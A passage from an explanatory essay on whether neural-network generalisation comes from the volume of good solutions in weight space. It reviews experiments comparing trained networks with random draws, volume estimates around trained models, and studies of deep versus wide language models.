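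*Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?* (2022) argues that if bad solutions are a tiny fraction of those that fit the training data, gradient descent could keep finding them only if it had an exponential bias towards them. By the same reasoning, if good solutions fill only 10⁻²⁰ of the fitting volume and training still finds them most of the time, it must be, on average, more than 10²⁰ times as likely to reach a given volume of good solutions as an equal volume of bad ones. Whether gradient descent has biases this strong is an empirical question.

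### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They did this a million times from fresh random weights, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. After each run, they recorded its answers on the same 100 test images. Each set of answers counted as one function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

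Guess and check could never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers approximated it with the infinite-width Gaussian process described earlier and drew a million functions from its posterior. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, compared with 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. A few dozen functions made up 90% of each sample, and the frequency of each one typically differed between the two methods by no more than a factor of ten.

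Some of this agreement follows from accuracy alone. Only 166,751 of the 10³⁰ functions make three errors or fewer, so any two accurate methods mostly produce functions from the same small group. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent. This makes a function's probability close to the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image, so two methods can agree closely just because they tend to misclassify the same images.

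Methods with similar accuracy can still find different functions. Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its error was 1.69%, between the other two, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the trained networks. The Gaussian process, which involves no gradient descent, matched the trained networks better.

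The correlation also held for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a network that classified film reviews, and for several variants of gradient descent. But with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, raising the number of images per step from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The prior was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues regard such effects as secondary. They think volumes explain why the error is a few per cent instead of 50%, and the optimiser explains the smaller differences within that range.

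The agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian-process draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Gradient descent found nearly all the high-volume functions, but it also found many low-volume ones. Its average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. They suggest that random labels make the volumes less unequal, so the optimiser can influence the result more.

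### Dependence on very wide networks

The Gaussian process represents random networks of infinite width, so this experiment compares those with trained networks of finite width. It cannot show whether a function's volume changes as a network gets wider. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found larger differences when they sampled directly from the posteriors of finite networks. The experiments also require retraining a network many thousands of times, which is practical only for small networks and tasks, as *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* points out.

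In the main experiment, the Gaussian process's outputs on the training images also had to be close to 1 or −1, which is stricter than guess and check, where any output with the right sign is accepted. This may help explain why the Gaussian process did so well when Peleg and Hein's random networks did not. Mingard and colleagues also ran tests that required only the right sign, and the match was looser, which they attribute to a further approximation in the calculation. In those tests they computed volumes only for functions that training had found, so they could not have detected large-volume functions that training misses.

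The task matters too. The fixed kernel of an infinitely wide network works well for telling digits apart, but it can fail when the network must discover which inputs matter, as in the parity example. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calculates that gradient descent can match exact Bayesian inference at infinite width, but not at finite width. The training settings that produce the match leave the hidden layers unchanged, whereas exact Bayesian inference adapts them when the width is finite.

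*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Mingard, Nam and Louis, 2025) studies the posterior of networks with two layers of weights. Its theory reduces to a fixed-kernel method at infinite width, but at finite width it predicts that networks abruptly align with the target. Random draws that fit the data can therefore show feature learning too, which the Gaussian-process approximation leaves out. So a difference between a trained network and the Gaussian process could come from the network's finite width instead of from gradient descent.

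### Solutions that random draws rarely reach

*Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which gradient-based training does not follow the volumes. The first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the remaining weights, each of which is −1 or 1. A simpler network provides the labels. With enough trainable weights, solutions exist but are isolated, meaning that few nearby configurations also fit the training data. With still more weights, dense regions of solutions appear, and these generalise well.

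The isolated solutions remain exponentially more numerous even in very large networks, and they generalise poorly. A method that samples all solutions equally would almost always find an isolated one, but it would take exponentially long. Baldassi and colleagues tested several faster algorithms, and none found a solution until the dense regions existed. In such a model, the volume ratio favours the isolated solutions, but the density ratio favours the dense ones by even more. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) likewise concludes that the solutions most relevant to algorithms belong to clusters and are atypical.

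These calculations use methods from statistical physics that are only partly rigorous. Binary weights may also exaggerate the conflict, because an isolated solution counts as much as one surrounded by other solutions. With continuous weights, a solution that fails after a tiny change has almost no volume around it, so solutions that tolerate such changes already have more volume. Isolated solutions could still make up most of the total volume, but only if there were enough of them to compensate for their small size.

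Pakman and colleagues also used binary weights and found that gradient descent reached atypical regions when data were scarce. The randomness of small-batch training does not seem to be the cause. For their base network with 600 MNIST images, stochastic gradient descent scored 81.7% and gradient descent on the whole training set scored 88.5%. Using the whole training set gave the higher average in 16 of their 18 comparisons. Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent had the same kind of advantage over random draws with continuous weights, so binary weights cannot be the only reason.

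The amount of training data explains why some of these results differ from the million-network experiment. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 images, and the agreement became closer as they increased the training set from 1,000 images to 20,000. When nearly every random configuration that fits the training data is already accurate, the optimiser can add little accuracy.

Trained networks can also be worse than typical ones in ways that test accuracy does not measure. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares trained networks with networks sampled according to volume on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value. Both kinds solved the original task and then had to memorise new, noisy data. Afterwards, the volume-sampled networks were still about 95% accurate on the original task's test data, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. The volume-sampled networks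 also spread their weights over more independent directions.

Stochastic gradient descent is more likely to end at some configurations than others, even when they compute exactly the same function. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies the earlier network that multiplies its input by ab, trained on noisy examples of a target multiplier of 1. The weights quickly reach the curve ab = 1, then drift along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the random variation between examples disturbs them least. The average squared gradient is 8 at these points and about 400 at (10, 0.1).

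Volume favours the same points, but more weakly. With a small tolerance and a flat prior, the band of near-solutions around (10, 0.1) is about a seventh as thick as the band around (1, 1), so random draws would still land all along the curve. This preference cannot affect generalisation here, because the function never changes, but it can depend on depth. In larger networks with skip connections, Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with a product of two, without changing which functions the networks could represent. The weights then shrank to zero, so the signal passed only through the skip connections. Adding linear layers can therefore change optimiser bias as well as volume.

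### The volume around one trained network

For networks too large for guess and check, researchers can estimate the volume of the region around a trained configuration. Scherlis and Belrose move the weights in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, and record the distance r. In a network with n weights, the volume under a flat prior is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. With 3.4 million weights, a direction where r is 1% larger counts about 10¹⁴⁷⁰⁰ times as much, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the largest r sampled. Random sampling nearly always misses the directions with the largest r, which makes the estimate far too low.

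Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often in directions that appear flat from the optimiser's records. They also weight the region by the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights, which keeps its volume finite. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability that a random draw lands in the region at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 powers of ten for each of its 31 million weights. They do not know how close this is to the true figure, but their results suggest that such estimates at least correlate with the true volumes.

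One comparison used an image classifier trained to fit its training data but do badly on other images. At the end of training, the region around this "poisoned" network was smaller than the region around a normal one, as the volume hypothesis would predict. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger region.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* measures regions where the training loss stays below a threshold, usually 0.1. It compares networks trained on different amounts of data, but measures the loss for all of them on the same small training set. A network trained on 60 MNIST images reaches about 67.5% test accuracy, while one trained on all 60,000 reaches 97.7%. Both fit the 60 images, but the less accurate network has the larger region.

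Networks trained on additional wrong labels also had smaller regions than normally trained networks. Normal training therefore found a larger region than those around both much better and much worse solutions. This supports the idea that gradient descent favours volume, but not that the largest region generalises best. Adding training images rules out the large, mediocre regions, and training then finds regions that were relatively small before.

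This pattern held for image classification but not for every task. On modular arithmetic and on a task of separating points along a spiral, networks trained on larger datasets sometimes ended in smaller regions than networks trained on even more data. On modular arithmetic, the region also shrank steadily during long training while test accuracy rose. By contrast, when the researchers kept the data fixed and changed only the optimiser, networks in larger regions were usually more accurate.

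Neither study measures the share of the fitting volume that generalises. Scherlis and Belrose measure regions where the predictions stay similar, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* measures regions where the training loss stays low. Both measure only the part of a region that straight lines from one trained network can reach. Suppose each good region, where networks generalise, has a million times the volume of each bad one, but there are a billion times as many bad regions. The bad regions then still hold 99.9% of the volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* suggests that many small regions could explain its exceptions.

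The estimates also provide little evidence about width and depth, because *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compares volumes only within one architecture at a time. It does measure how quickly the regions shrink with more data, and depth made almost no difference to this. When the number of MNIST images increased a thousandfold, the largest distance fell to about 28% of its original value in a standard fully connected network and 29% in a deeper one.

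### Wide and deep models of equal size

Studies of trained language models compare shapes more fairly than the guess-and-check experiments do, because they usually hold the number of weights constant. Most of these models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) approximates the number of weights as a constant times depth times width squared, so a model with four times as many layers must be half as wide to have the same number of weights.

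The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two language models that use the same amount of computation and have 1.01 billion weights each, excluding those that represent individual words. The model with 36 layers did consistently better than the wider one with 9. Earlier results were less clear. According to the report, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that performance depends mostly on size and only weakly on shape, while Tay and colleagues found in 2022 that deeper, narrower models adapt better to new tasks.

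*The Depth Delusion* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with larger models. At about 7 billion weights, a model with 32 layers reached a test loss of 2.298, and one with 64 narrower layers reached 2.417. The deeper model therefore gave the correct next piece of text about 11% less probability on average. The paper recommends making models about 2.2 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep for each tenfold increase in computing power.

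*Falcon Perception* (2026) tests five shapes of a model that handles both images and text, each with about 300 million weights. The two best shapes, with 42 and 20 layers, scored within a point of each other. The 54-layer shape did worse than the 72-layer one, so performance did not rise or fall steadily with depth.

| Study | Weights | Deeper shape | Wider shape | Better shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
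| *Index SLM Technical Report* | 1.01 billion | 36 layers | 9 layers | Deeper |
| *The Depth Delusion* | About 7 billion | 64 layers, width 2,896 | 32 layers, width 4,096 | Wider |
| *Falcon Perception* (best two of five) | About 300 million | 42 layers, width 512 | 20 layers, width 768 | Deeper, by 0.8 points |

These results may conflict less than they seem to. The better model in each row has between 32 and 42 layers, so 9 layers may be too few and 64 too many. But the three studies used different data, tasks and model sizes, and they tested only a few depths. Golubeva and colleagues' wide, sparse image classifiers beat narrower, dense ones with the same number of weights, but that comparison kept the depth fixed.

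### Why trained results reveal little about volumes

When a trained network of one shape outperforms another, the cause could be expressive power, ease of training or volume. The 9-layer model may be unable to compute some functions that the 36-layer one can. Training may have failed to find a better function that the 64-layer model can compute. We can't tell which cause is responsible from the loss alone, though *The Depth Delusion* treats the deep model's higher loss as proof that its extra weights are not learning.

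Training settings can also determine the result. In a separate test, the *Index SLM Technical Report* raised the peak learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, from 0.0002 to 0.0005 in a model with a billion weights. The model did clearly better throughout training, although its shape and the functions it could compute stayed the same. If two shapes need different learning rates, a comparison that uses the same rate for both could favour either one.

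Language models also rarely reach the perfect fit to training data that the volume hypothesis assumes. They typically train on far more tokens than they have weights, and their training loss stays well above zero. Comparing their losses therefore mostly shows how well each shape captures the training data, not which of many perfect fits training finds.

The theory gives little reason to expect depth to have large effects on volume in networks of these shapes. In simple random networks, the collapse towards low rank depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is about 0.02 for the 64-layer model and 0.08 for the 42-layer one. Transformers also have skip connections and rescale their signals between layers, so the theorems about simple networks do not apply to them directly.

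To separate the causes, an experiment must train networks of two shapes until they fit the same data equally well, and also sample random weight configurations that fit it. Peleg and Hein did this for small image classifiers, although they did not keep the number of weights equal. Width helped their trained networks but not their random ones, so it changed the density ratio and left the volume ratio almost the same. From the trained networks alone, someone could easily have concluded that good solutions take up a larger share of the volume in wider networks.
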